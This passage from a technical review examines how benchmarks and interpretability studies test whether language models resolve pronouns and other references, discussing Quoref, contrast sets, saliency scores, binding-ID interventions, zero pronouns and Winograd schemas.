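Contrast sets start from existing questions, so they keep the same topics and much of the wording. Wu and colleagues went back to the passages and wrote new questions under stricter rules. Each question has to connect an anaphor with a more informative antecedent, such as a pronoun with a name. The two mentions also have to be in different sentences, which rules out questions like the one about who wants to quit the job, where "Frankie" and "he" share a sentence.

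Wu and colleagues' guidelines also favoured passages with many different names, which give a reader more candidates to choose from, and those with many pronouns, which give the writer more references to ask about. The guidelines did not call for an adversary model. A computer science student followed them to write 200 questions on passages from Quoref's development set, so any change in scores would not come from unfamiliar subject matter.

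One passage is about the song "Diamonds", which entered the Canadian Hot 100 at number nine. A later sentence reads, "It remained atop of it for four consecutive weeks". The question asks for the full name of the chart that the song topped for four weeks. To answer, a reader has to work out that the first "it" is the song and the second is the chart, then find the chart's name in an earlier sentence.

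Another example works less well. The passage is about John Frusciante's solo career, and the question is "Who did release an EP called Sect In Sgt?" A model can answer it by naming the subject of the passage, a shortcut that often worked on Quoref. The odd grammar may also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to coreference. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of the new questions and found that a person could answer them all, but did not measure a human F1 on the set.

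They repeated their five shortcut tests on the new questions:

| Test | Quoref development set (%) | New questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random name | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| Question word only | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| No question | 21.5 | 11.6 |
| Answer in the most similar sentence | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Trained on that sentence alone | 50.7 | 35.4 |

On the new set, the shares for a random name, the question word and no question are close to those on the questions generated from CoNLL-2012, which Wu and colleagues use as their standard for natural coreference. But the share for the model trained on single sentences is 35.4% on the new set and 9.9% on the generated questions.

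As with the CoNLL-2012 questions, some of the drop may reflect harder questions. The single-sentence model's 50.7% on Quoref is about 60% of TASE's F1 after normal training, and its 35.4% on the new questions is about 53% of TASE's F1 there. The comparison is rough because F1 gives partial credit and the single-sentence model's score does not, but it suggests that the new rules reduced this shortcut less than it appears from the table.

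### Where TASE lost its points

TASE scored 84.7 on Quoref's test set and 66.5 on the new questions, while RoBERTa scored 79.7 and 64.4. These falls of about 18 and 15 points are much too large to be explained by chance variation in the 200 questions the student wrote. Each question's F1 lies between 0 and 1, so when the average is near 0.65, the standard deviation is at most about 0.48. Assuming the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error is therefore at most about 6.6 points either way. This margin doesn't cover the effect of having a single writer, since another writer following the same rules might choose and phrase questions differently.

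The fall could be because the new set contains fewer questions that a single-sentence model can answer, or because TASE does worse on questions of the same kind. The published scores can be used to calculate how much each cause contributed, starting from TASE's score of 84.05 on the development set, which has the same passages as the new questions.

| Questions | Share of Quoref | TASE's F1 on Quoref | Share of new set | TASE's F1 on new set |
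|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence model is right | 50.7% | 94.84 | 35.4% | 89.04 |
| Single-sentence model is wrong | 49.3% | 72.95 | 64.6% | 54.15 |
| All | 100% | 84.05 | 100% | 66.48 |

If TASE had kept its Quoref score on each kind of question and only the mix had changed, it would have scored 80.7, a fall of 3.4 points. If the mix had stayed the same and only TASE's scores on each kind had fallen, it would have scored 71.8, 5.4 points above its actual score. The changed mix therefore explains between 3 and 5 points of the 17.6-point fall, and lower scores within each kind explain the other 12 to 14.

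Most of that loss is on the questions that the single-sentence model gets wrong, where TASE's score fell by 18.8 points. RoBERTa's score likewise fell by 15.5 points on those questions and by only 5.8 on the ones the single-sentence model gets right. This fits Wu and colleagues' argument that Quoref's references are easier than those their rules produce. Clumsier wording in the new questions could also explain the pattern, and without a human score on the new set, there is no way to tell how much each explanation contributes.

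### Training on coreference annotations

Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the models on these questions by training them on the questions they had generated from the coreference chains in CoNLL-2012. BART hides a phrase in a sentence and writes a question that the phrase would answer. In one passage, an angel holds "a large chain" and later ties up a dragon with "the chain". If BART hides "the chain", the question is what the angel tied the dragon with, and the expected answer is the earlier mention, "a large chain".

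Wu and colleagues kept a question only if the hidden phrase was an anaphor in a marked chain. This left 18,906 questions, almost as many as the 19,399 in Quoref's training set. The version that keeps the original sentence and marks the anaphor in it has 89,403 examples.

The generated questions are noisy, so in their main experiment Wu and colleagues trained each model on them first and then on Quoref. For comparison, they did the same with 86,588 questions from SQuAD, which give practice at answering questions but seldom require coreference. Every model in the table finished with the same training on Quoref.

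| Model and earlier training | F1, new questions | F1, Quoref test set | F1, contrast-set edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASE, none | 66.5 | 84.7 | 73.4 |
| TASE, SQuAD | 68.0 | 87.0 | 78.3 |
| TASE, generated questions | 73.0 | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| TASE, marked sentences | 73.1 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| TASE, marked sentences and generated questions | 68.1 | 85.7 | 76.5 |
| RoBERTa, none | 64.4 | 79.7 | 70.0 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 64.9 | 79.8 | 69.5 |
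| RoBERTa, generated questions | 66.6 | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| RoBERTa, marked sentences | 60.1 | 73.7 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa, marked sentences and generated questions | 58.2 | 73.7 | 57.2 |

Training on the generated questions raised TASE's score on the new set by 6.5 points, compared with 1.5 for training on SQuAD. This is the best evidence that TASE learned something about coreference from the generated questions, since SQuAD supplied over four times as many questions, with cleaner wording and Wikipedia passages like Quoref's. The gain from the generated questions was also larger on the questions that the single-sentence model missed (7.5 points) than on the others (4.7).

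However, the gain is not very stable. When Wu and colleagues trained TASE on the marked sentences, then on the generated questions and finally on Quoref, it scored only 68.1, about the same as after SQuAD. This is strange, because each kind of coreference data had helped much more by itself. A gain of 6.5 points on 200 questions is about 13 more full answers, and chance differences between training runs may account for part of it. On the Quoref test set and the contrast-set edits, SQuAD helped TASE more than any of the coreference data did.

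RoBERTa's results are weaker still. The generated questions raised its score on the new set by 2.3 points, or four to five questions, but lowered its scores on the Quoref test set and the edits. The marked sentences lowered all three scores. TASE is built on RoBERTa, so if the extra training had taught the underlying language model to resolve references, both models should have benefited. Wu and colleagues conclude that the coreference data improved the reasoning of both, but RoBERTa's only gain, on the new set, is well within the margin of error.

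A model trained only on SQuAD can answer many Quoref questions. Gupta and colleagues trained 19 models of various sizes on SQuAD, and among those that did well on SQuAD itself, the highest F1 on Quoref was 64.1. That model could not have learned the habits of Quoref's question writers, so its score must come from what it learned in pretraining and from cues that the two benchmarks share.

Even after training on the generated questions, TASE scored only 61.7 on the new questions that the single-sentence model missed, against 93.7 on the others. Wu and colleagues think the conversion may be partly responsible, because it always uses the closest suitable mention as the answer, which gives the model little practice with distant references. They suggest adding another question for each anaphor, with the entity's first mention in the text as the answer.

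## Checking whether the model used the coreference chain

A model may answer edited questions correctly without reaching the answers in the way the question writer intended. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) therefore examined which words a model relied on as well as whether it was right. The paper defines a system as having human-level competence at a task if it does the task correctly, relies mostly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant, and keeps doing so when the material changes in ways that would not trouble such a speaker.

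The relevant information can include patterns that nobody has noticed yet. For a program that predicts health outcomes, an unknown interaction between two drugs would count as relevant because experts would accept the pattern once they saw it, but the release dates of Marvel films would not.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues break the reasoning expected for coreference into steps. Suppose the passage is "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the US. He was born in Hawaii" and the question is "Who was born in Hawaii?" A reader should interpret the question as asking for a person with a certain birthplace, match "Hawaii" in the question to "Hawaii" in the passage, and then resolve "He" to "Barack Obama". Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested only the last step, because most entities in their questions are worded the same way in the passage and are easy to match.

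### One hundred edited questions

They fine-tuned four sizes of BERT and the large RoBERTa on Quoref. Quoref doesn't record which coreference chain each question depends on, so they ran coreference software on the passages and kept the questions whose relevant chain contained the answer. This left 1,329 of the 2,418 development questions, or 55%, from which they chose 100 to edit by hand. Each edit adds a sentence that makes someone else the right answer and leaves the old answer in the passage.

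In one passage, the composer Górecki says, "I had a grandfather who was in Dachau, an aunt in Auschwitz." The question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt at Auschwitz. In the edited version, Górecki also has a nephew named Mike Wazowski, and the next sentence says that "He" had the aunt, so the answer changes from "Górecki" to "Wazowski". A model that always returns the most frequent entity can't get both versions right.

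| Model | F1, original questions | F1, edited questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 21.3 |
| BERT, large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 35.4 |
| BERT, base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 43.3 |
| BERT, medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| BERT, small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 37.8 |

Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models do not follow the expected steps for coreference. The Wazowski example supports this conclusion, because the edited version is arguably easier for a person. In the edited version, "he" comes right after the name it refers to, whereas the original requires working out who "I" is in a quotation. Even a model that picks the nearest name would get the edited version right.

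The conclusion seems too strong for the large RoBERTa, though. A model that only followed the main entity would score close to zero on edits like this one, and RoBERTa scored 70.7. It apparently followed the changed reference in most cases, but not in a substantial minority. Some of the lost points may also come from answers that add "Mike" to "Wazowski". There is no human score on the edited questions for comparison, and some of the insertions are odd (Mike Wazowski is a character in the film *Monsters, Inc.*). With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of at most about ten points either way, so chance can't explain falls of this size.

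The 100 questions are also easier than Quoref as a whole. RoBERTa scored 82.1 on the full development set and 92.0 on the originals chosen for editing. This is unsurprising, because the selection included only questions for which software could find a chain containing the answer. We can therefore learn little from the results about how models handle Quoref's harder references.

The same study included questions that compare two things, such as which of two films came out earlier. Replacing "earlier" with "later" barely lowered RoBERTa's F1, from 99.4 to 98.9. But when Ray Choudhury and colleagues used words absent from the training questions, such as "more junior" in place of "older", its F1 fell to 77.2. RoBERTa had apparently learned what to do with particular words and only partly learned to compare. They did not test unfamiliar wording for coreference, where the models had already done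 badly on the simpler edits.

### Which words influenced the answer

To test whether models relied on the right information, Ray Choudhury and colleagues calculated saliency scores, which estimate how much each input word influenced the answer. They used two methods, both applied to the model's score for the first word of its answer.

Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a placeholder, called a mask, and measures how much the score changes. If masking "He" in the Obama passage sharply lowers the score for "Barack", then "He" has high saliency.

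Integrated gradients estimates how much each word affected the model's score without deleting any words. It starts with an input in which every word is a mask and moves in small steps to the real input. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly, and it adds up these gradients. This gives a long list of numbers for each word. Ray Choudhury and colleagues reduced the list to a single number by taking the square root of the sum of the squares. The result can't be negative, so it measures how strongly a word affected the score but not whether the word raised or lowered it.

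They chose this way of reducing the list after checking how often it gave false alarms. Two groups made by randomly splitting a passage's words should have about the same average saliency. A test at the 5% significance level found a difference in 5.2% to 7.3% of cases, about what chance would produce. Two other ways of reducing the list gave false alarms in 11.3% to 28.9% of cases. For occlusion, the rate was 5.6% to 8.2%.

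Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared the average saliency of the words in the relevant chain with that of the other words in the passage, leaving out words that also appear in the question. They count the two kinds of evidence as aligned on a question if the model answers both the original and the edited version exactly right and the chain's words have significantly higher saliency. The alignment score is the share of questions on which the evidence aligns.

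| Model | Alignment (%), integrated gradients | Alignment (%), occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT, large | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT, base | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT, medium | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT, small | 83.3 | 33.3 |

According to occlusion, larger models rely more on the chain, but according to integrated gradients, the two smallest models rely on it most, although they did worst on the edited questions.

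Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may not capture how the models work, or that the method may be accurate and heavy reliance on the expected words may be a bad sign. In support of the second explanation, they report that the smallest BERT got 87% of comparison questions right when the question contained "earlier", "first" or "older", which were common in training, and 28% right otherwise. It may have reacted strongly to a few familiar words without learning to compare.

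A simpler explanation is that the small models' percentages are based on very few questions. The smallest BERT had an F1 of 29.4 on the edited questions, so it can't have answered more than 29 of the 100 exactly right. Its alignment of 83.3% is possible only if the calculation leaves out the questions it got wrong. The scores for different models therefore cover different sets of questions, and the smallest model's set is probably the easiest.

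Ray Choudhury and colleagues also selected questions whose answers were part of the chain. Hiding the answer is likely to lower a model's score for it, however the model found it. The chain could therefore have high saliency even for a model that ignored every pronoun and returned the most frequent name. A better test of whether the model used the link would have compared the pronouns alone with similar words elsewhere in the passage.

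### What simple rules can answer

If the models don't follow the chain, they must be doing something else. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried to reproduce it with a program that picks the passage sentence most similar to the question and then returns a name of the right type from that sentence, such as a place for a "where" question. They tried four ways of choosing the sentence:

| Sentence chosen by | F1 on Quoref |
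|---|---|
| Most words in common with the question | 21.5 |
| Closest meaning, according to a language model | 20.4 |
| Longest sequence of words shared with the question | 17.2 |
| First sentence of the passage | 12.3 |

The best version scored 21.5, against 50.9 for the smallest BERT, so even the weakest fine-tuned model used a better strategy or combined several. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that such strategies may not make sense to people, who have trouble predicting a weak model's answers even when they see its saliency scores.

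The rules also omit a useful shortcut, which is to return the most frequent entity. The passage-only BERT reached 29.3 mostly by doing this, so adding it to the program would probably have closed some of the gap. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from following references and how much from shortcuts that nobody has described.

### Training on marked chains

Dua and colleagues tried to influence a model's reasoning during training, rather than infer it afterward from saliency scores. They used the chains that workers had highlighted for 2,000 Quoref questions, and trained XLNet to predict the highlighted words along with the answer. They added a penalty for each word that the model wrongly included in the chain or left out. A smaller penalty for every word it selected discouraged it from selecting the whole passage.

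They wanted to know whether this would counteract a bias in the data. About 65% of Quoref's answers are names that appear in the first sentence of the passage, usually because a plot summary introduces its protagonist there. They trained on 5,000 questions with the usual bias and tested on a set in which only half of the answers came from the first sentence. They then compared two ways of spending another $100, which at their prices buys either about 143 more questions or highlighted chains for 1,000 existing ones.

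| Training data | F1 on the balanced set | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 questions | 61.8 | 103 |
| With $100 of extra questions | 62.7 | 109 |
| With $100 of highlighted chains | 64.3 | 97 |

Confusion loss measures how far a model's mistakes concentrate on particular answers. A lower number is better, and 87 would mean the mistakes were spread as evenly as possible. The chains reduced the concentration, but the extra questions increased it, presumably because they had the same bias as the first 5,000.

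Training with the chains gave an F1 score 1.6 points higher than training with the extra questions. The gain is small, but it is encouraging evidence that a model can learn something from chains that it doesn't learn from more answers. The scores cover both halves of the balanced set, so they don't show whether the improvement came from answers outside the first sentence. The training also doesn't force the model to use the chain, so XLNet could learn to predict the right words and still choose its answer in some other way. Dua and colleagues suggest that models designed around such annotations might gain more.

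### Linking the question to the passage

A chain connects mentions within a passage, but the question contains mentions too. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, developed a way to record the links between the two for questions that people had typed into Google. One question is "how many seats in university of michigan stadium". The passage introduces Michigan Stadium and later states, "Its official capacity is 107,601." The annotator works in this order:

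1. Choose one sentence that answers the question once the reader has resolved its references. Here, it is the sentence about capacity.
2. Mark the answer, "107,601".
3. Mark each pair of expressions in the question and the sentence that refer to the same thing. Here, "university of michigan stadium" in the question goes with "Its" in the sentence.

A program then replaces the linked expressions with X and gets a pattern: "X's official capacity is ANSWER" answers "how many seats in X".

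If the answer is a pronoun, the annotator also records what it refers to. For the question of who won Wimbledon in 2019, the sentence is "She won Wimbledon in 2019", and the annotator links "She" to "Simona Halep" in the sentence before. For the Motteux passage, an annotator using this scheme would record "his" as the friend of "Emily Lamb" and link it to "John Motteux".

Lamm and colleagues marked 8,991 examples. Among those with a correct short answer, 77% fitted the scheme, and most of the rest needed more than one sentence to justify the answer. Of 100 links they examined closely, only 12 joined expressions with identical wording, so matching words would miss most of them. In the passage, 50 of the linked expressions were proper names, 21 were descriptions that depend on earlier text, such as "the series", and nine were pronouns. Ordinary search questions thus seem to involve pronouns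 less often than Quoref questions, 69% of which involved them in a sample examined by Quoref's creators.

A standard coreference model trained on OntoNotes found the links with an F1 of just 35.9, which rose to 64.6 after further training on the new annotations. Lamm and colleagues then trained one model to give both the answer and the links. It answered correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model trained to give answers alone, although the annotated examples made up only 6% of the question-answering data.

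The links that this model produces still don't show how it found its answer. Lamm and colleagues call an explanation faithful if changing it would change the answer. Their model predicts the answer first, without using the links, so it could link "Its" to the wrong stadium and still answer "107,601". They acknowledge this and leave faithful explanations to future work. The links may still help people judge whether a system's answer is right. In a study with 354 participants, accuracy at this task rose from 67.5% to 70.2% when the researchers highlighted the linked expressions, though the researchers had written those explanations by hand.

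### Swapping a link inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each word. Most of this work concerns binding, or keeping track of which fact belongs to which entity. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses two-sentence texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer which city Bob lives in, the model has to know that Thailand's capital is Bangkok and connect Thailand with Bob.

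Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to its activations for each name and each country. Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. Each tag is a list of numbers, so the activation for a country *a* in the *k*-th pair is roughly

activation = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. They tested this on LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, as follows:

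1. They ran the model on many two-sentence texts and recorded its activations for the first and the second country.
2. They subtracted the average for the first country from the average for the second. The countries varied from text to text, so their own contributions cancelled out and left the difference between the two tags.
3. They ran the model on a new text, added this difference to the activation for the first country, and subtracted it from the second. France now had Bob's tag and Thailand had Alice's, although the text was the same.
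4. They asked about both people and scored the answers against the original text.

If the tags do the binding, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

| Change to the activations | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
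| Same changes with random numbers | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Guessing between two cities would give an accuracy of 0.5, so a value near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, and accuracy recovers. Random changes of the same size have no effect, so the model isn't confused by just any disturbance.

This is stronger evidence than a saliency score because the researchers predicted which wrong answer a specific change would cause, and the model gave it. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, but the evidence is limited because they also found a question-answering task that the model solved in another way.

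### Position, recency and stereotypes

Early studies mostly found that models retrieve entities by position. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model works out that "pie" is in the second clause and returns the name from that clause. Later work suggests that models combine several methods. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports that one position-tracking mechanism stayed essentially the same when a model was fine-tuned on mathematics, and that the fine-tuned model handled the positions better. If this also holds for reading tasks, training on Quoref may improve a model's existing way of tracking entities instead of teaching it a new one.

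*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that position becomes unreliable in longer lists. With 20 pairs in the text, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of a small Google model's behaviour in the middle. There, the model relied more on two other signals. One links the word in the question to its partner, such as "pie" to "Ann", and the other points directly to the answer word. When a formula combined all three signals, its predictions for the next word had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.44 for position alone.

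In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) extended this to texts with several facts about each person, such as where Sean was born and where he lives. They found that two 8-billion-parameter models arrange these facts in a kind of grid, with people along one side and relations along the other. Moving an activation from one cell of the grid towards another changed which answer the model favoured.

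A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, trained a simple classifier to read character traits from the activations of Qwen3-32B. While the model was processing the description of one character, the classifier could also read the previous character's trait. The model used this second copy of the trait to work out who came after whom, but not to answer direct questions such as which character is tall. So finding information about Motteux in the activations for "his" doesn't show that the model's answer depends on it.

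Bogdan and Lindsey also found a sentence structure that many models handle poorly. It begins "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", so "food" has to be bound to both people. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other fairly large models struggled with questions about such sentences, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly. The methods found in small open models may therefore be a poor guide to how today's best models keep track of people.

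In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) examined the attention heads of Qwen3-1.7B, the units that carry out its attention. In sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", one head connected "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary". Dang and colleagues think this head may play no direct part in choosing the next pronoun, even though its connections look like a small coreference map. They are also unsure whether the group of heads they found serves only coreference.

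The other study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring. It gave models short texts in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and had them fill in the pronoun for the technician. A model could use the pronoun that the text gives the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or choose the one that people stereotypically associate with the job. A formula combining these three tendencies matched the behaviour of ten models with a similarity of 0.92 to nearly 1. Recency and stereotype had most of the weight in the formula, and removing the first tendency often made no difference. When Trinley and colleagues switched off a single attention head that copied recent words in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model's accuracy on 50 examples rose from 46% to 90%. The model evidently had the information it needed, but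 usually repeated the recent pronoun instead.

### From Alice and Bob to a film plot

These texts differ a lot from a Quoref passage, which may mention its protagonist a dozen times under several names. In the binding studies, the question usually repeats a word from the text exactly, and the model doesn't have to resolve a pronoun to answer it. Bob, for example, is called "Bob" throughout. To answer the question about the Motteux passage, the model has to bind a fact to a mention, but it also has to resolve coreference by linking "his" to "John Motteux".

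The pronoun studies include that step, but in templates of one to three sentences, which Trinley and colleagues acknowledge may not represent how reference works in ordinary writing. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) uses even simpler material, with objects in lettered boxes and a single swap between them, and leaves natural stories to future work.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues came closest on length, adding up to 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the pairs. The combination of methods still worked well with less filler. With the most filler, the signal from position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair, and the signal from the matching word weakened. But they chose filler without entities to track, whereas the sentences between a name and its pronoun in a film plot are usually full of other characters.

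The same kind of intervention could work on Quoref. A researcher could write two versions of the Sandringham passage, one where "his close friend" means Motteux's friend and one where it means Henley's. They could then run the model on both, copy the activations for "his" from the Henley version into the Motteux version, and ask for the friend's first name again. If the answer changed from "John" to "Henry", that would show it depended on what the model computed for that pronoun.

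## Asking language models what an expression refers to

Swapping activations requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers seldom have for the leading models. Testers without it can give a model a passage, mark one expression and ask for its antecedent. In the Sandringham passage, they would mark "his" in "his close friend, Emily Lamb" and ask whom it refers to. Answering the Quoref question, which is about the first name of Lamb's close friend, also requires the model to find the right sentence and recognize that the answer depends on the pronoun.

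Asking a model directly what a pronoun refers to shows whether it can resolve the pronoun at all, which helps to diagnose a wrong answer such as "Emily". A correct answer doesn't show that the model resolves "his" while reading, because, like the children Joseph and colleagues discuss, it may do so only when someone draws attention to the word.

### Three formats

In the multiple-choice format, the model picks the antecedent from a list, such as Henley, Motteux and Lord Palmerston. In the free-answer format, it names the antecedent without being given a list. In the clustering format, the tester marks every mention in the passage and the model labels each one. All mentions of Motteux should get one label and all mentions of Henley another.

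| Format | Errors it reveals | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Quoref-style question | Failing to get from a pronoun to the requested name | Whether the model misread the pronoun, missed the sentence or worded the answer badly |
| Multiple choice | Which wrong candidate attracts the model | Answers outside the list, such as "Emily" if the list leaves her out |
| Free answer | Circular or irrelevant answers, such as "Lamb's friend" | Missed links between the other mentions |
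| Clustering | Which links the model missed | A single misread pronoun, which barely changes the total score |

Some testers compare the probabilities the model gives to the candidates and count the most probable one as its choice, instead of having it write an answer. The choice is then always one of the candidates, but a model that would have written nonsense still gets credit if the right candidate is slightly more probable than the others.

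### The same omitted pronouns in each format

*How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (Li, Chen and He, 2026) tests the same items in all three formats. A zero pronoun is one that the speaker leaves out. For example, someone asked in Chinese whether they saw Bill today can reply with the equivalent of "saw him" or just "saw". Li and colleagues used 172 documents from the Chinese part of OntoNotes, with 2,000 omitted pronouns that refer to something identifiable, and marked each gap for the model.

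A free answer counted as correct if it belonged to the gap's coreference chain. The clustering score measured how many characters the model's cluster shared with the correct chain.

| Model | Multiple choice, accuracy (%) | Free answer, accuracy (%) | Clustering, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 26.2 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.5 | 28.3 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.4 | 26.5 | 37.7 |
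| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.8 | 32.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21.0 | 31.6 | 4.7 |
| o4-mini | 19.4 | 29.1 | 26.5 |

Li and colleagues summarise these scores as 20% to 30%, and most of them are in that range. The exceptions depend on the format. GPT-4.1-mini was close to the best model on free answers but by far the worst at clustering, because it linked very few mentions and found only 2.5% of each correct chain on average. DeepSeek-R1 also missed most of the chain. About two-thirds of what it put in a cluster was right, but it found only 14% of the chain.

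The type of text matters as much as the format. On multiple choice, GPT-4.1-mini got 47% right in newswire reports and 5% in telephone calls. On free answers, it got 25% right in the reports and 37% in the calls. In a call, an omitted pronoun often stands for the speaker or the listener, so the right option is usually another pronoun. Li and colleagues found that the models preferred names and full descriptions, even when these referred to someone else. They suspect the long list of options confused the models, since free answers did not show the same problem.

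The typical error specific to free answers was a phrase that could not be the antecedent. In one passage, a man who vomits to keep his weight down says that if you walk through the jockeys' changing room, you will see how accepted the method is. The Chinese text leaves out the first "you". DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly chose the man in all three formats. Qwen3-8B also included him in its multiple-choice answer, but its free answer named the changing room and some toilets, which cannot be the subject of "walk".

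The scores may understate what the models can do. Li and colleagues give no human score for comparison. They also had the models translate 120 sentences containing 269 omitted pronouns into English. With the gaps marked, DeepSeek-R1 translated 79% of the pronouns correctly, compared with 36% when it got the plain text. Choosing "he" in a translation is easier than saying who "he" is, because "he" can refer to any man. Still, DeepSeek-R1 scored 32% on free answers, far enough below 79% to suggest that some of its failures came from how the question was asked.

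The multiple-choice scores are also uncertain. Li and colleagues say that an answer counts only if every option the model chose belongs to the chain. But in one of their examples they mark Qwen3-8B as right for choosing "mother", "thing" and "sweater" when only "mother" was correct, so the actual scoring may have been looser.

All seven models date from 2025, and Li and colleagues left out the most advanced reasoning models of the time because of their cost. The results are more informative about the three formats than about what the best models can do in late 2026.

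### Finding the mentions

Clustering requires someone to decide which expressions count as mentions, and that decision can change a score more than the choice of model does. The clearest evidence is from *Are Large Language Models Robust Coreference Resolvers?* (Le and Ritter, 2023), which compared the language models of that time with dcoref, a Stanford program from the early 2010s, on the English OntoNotes texts. Dcoref applies ten sets of hand-written rules, such as matching wording and agreement in gender and number, starting with the most reliable, and learns nothing from examples.

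Le and Ritter scored each system once with the mentions dcoref found and once with the mentions the annotators marked. Each score is the average of three standard measures of agreement with the annotators' chains.

| System | Mentions found by dcoref | Mentions marked by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| dcoref | 58.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 34.7 | 52.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 56.3 | 77.9 |
| InstructGPT | 60.1 | 80.8 |
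| GPT-4 | 62.9 | 88.4 |

Better mentions raised GPT-4's score by 25.5 points. With the mentions from dcoref, it scored only about four points higher than dcoref itself, and far below the 83.3 of a system that was trained on OntoNotes and found its own mentions.

InstructGPT did badly when it had to find the mentions itself. It found 19% of the descriptions that the annotators had marked, such as "the minister", while dcoref found 53%. In a news passage about Bill Clinton, it wrongly marked "Nine years" and missed "Mr. Clinton". When given the correct mentions, it made one mistake in the same passage and even linked the verb "claims" to the earlier "allegations of infidelity", as the annotators had.

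Much of what looked like weak coreference resolution was therefore disagreement about which expressions to mark, which a model can hardly guess without seeing the guidelines. Quoref questions avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to list mentions. These 2023 results are now of historical interest, and even at the time they were a poor measure of how well GPT-4 could follow a character through a story.

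### Winograd schemas

The best-known direct test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern published in 2012 and named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. It has 273 problems made of near-identical sentences. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", "he" refers to Jim, but if "yelled at" becomes "comforted", "he" refers to Kevin. Gender and number never help, so the reader has to know why people yell at or comfort each other.

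The pairs work like small contrast sets, and for years coreference software did poorly on them. Language models then did so well that some of the challenge's creators declared it solved in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

If the schemas are harder than ordinary pronouns, a system that beats another on the schemas should also beat it on ordinary text. Porada and Cheung (2024) call this the challenge set assumption and test it in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*.

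Eleven datasets were converted to one format, in which the system sees a short passage with a marked pronoun and chooses between two candidates. Five datasets contain schemas or similar problems that researchers wrote as tests. The other six contain pronouns from existing texts, including news, web forums, English exams and Wikipedia. One Wikipedia item describes a painter known for her portraits of "King Edward VII, Czar Nicholas II of Russia and his wife Alexandra", and the system has to decide whether "his" refers to the king or the czar.

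For the ordinary texts, Porada and Cheung used the sentence with the pronoun and the two sentences before it. They kept a pronoun only if exactly one earlier name or description in that passage was its antecedent, and they picked the wrong candidate at random from the other mentions.

Researchers tried four prompts from earlier work. The first asked the model for a free-form answer, which they checked by matching words. The second marked both candidates in brackets and asked what the pronoun referred to. The third was multiple choice, with "no antecedent" as an extra option, and the fourth used the clustering format. Accuracy varied with the prompt. Clustering was the least consistent across datasets for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an open model Meta released in 2024.

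### From schemas to ordinary pronouns

The assumption held when Porada and Cheung compared Llama 3.1 8B with dcoref. Given instructions but no examples, Llama was generally more accurate on both the constructed problems and the ordinary pronouns. The exceptions were a set of only 80 problems and some results with the clustering prompt.

It failed in a comparison of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with Maverick, a 2024 coreference system trained on the OntoNotes chains. Llama's prompt included 32 worked examples. The scores below are for three of the datasets, none of which Maverick was trained on.

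| Dataset | Maverick (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Both combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 71 | 82 | 84 |
| OntoGUM (varied texts, including web forums) | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| PreCo (English exams) | 94 | 88 | 95 |

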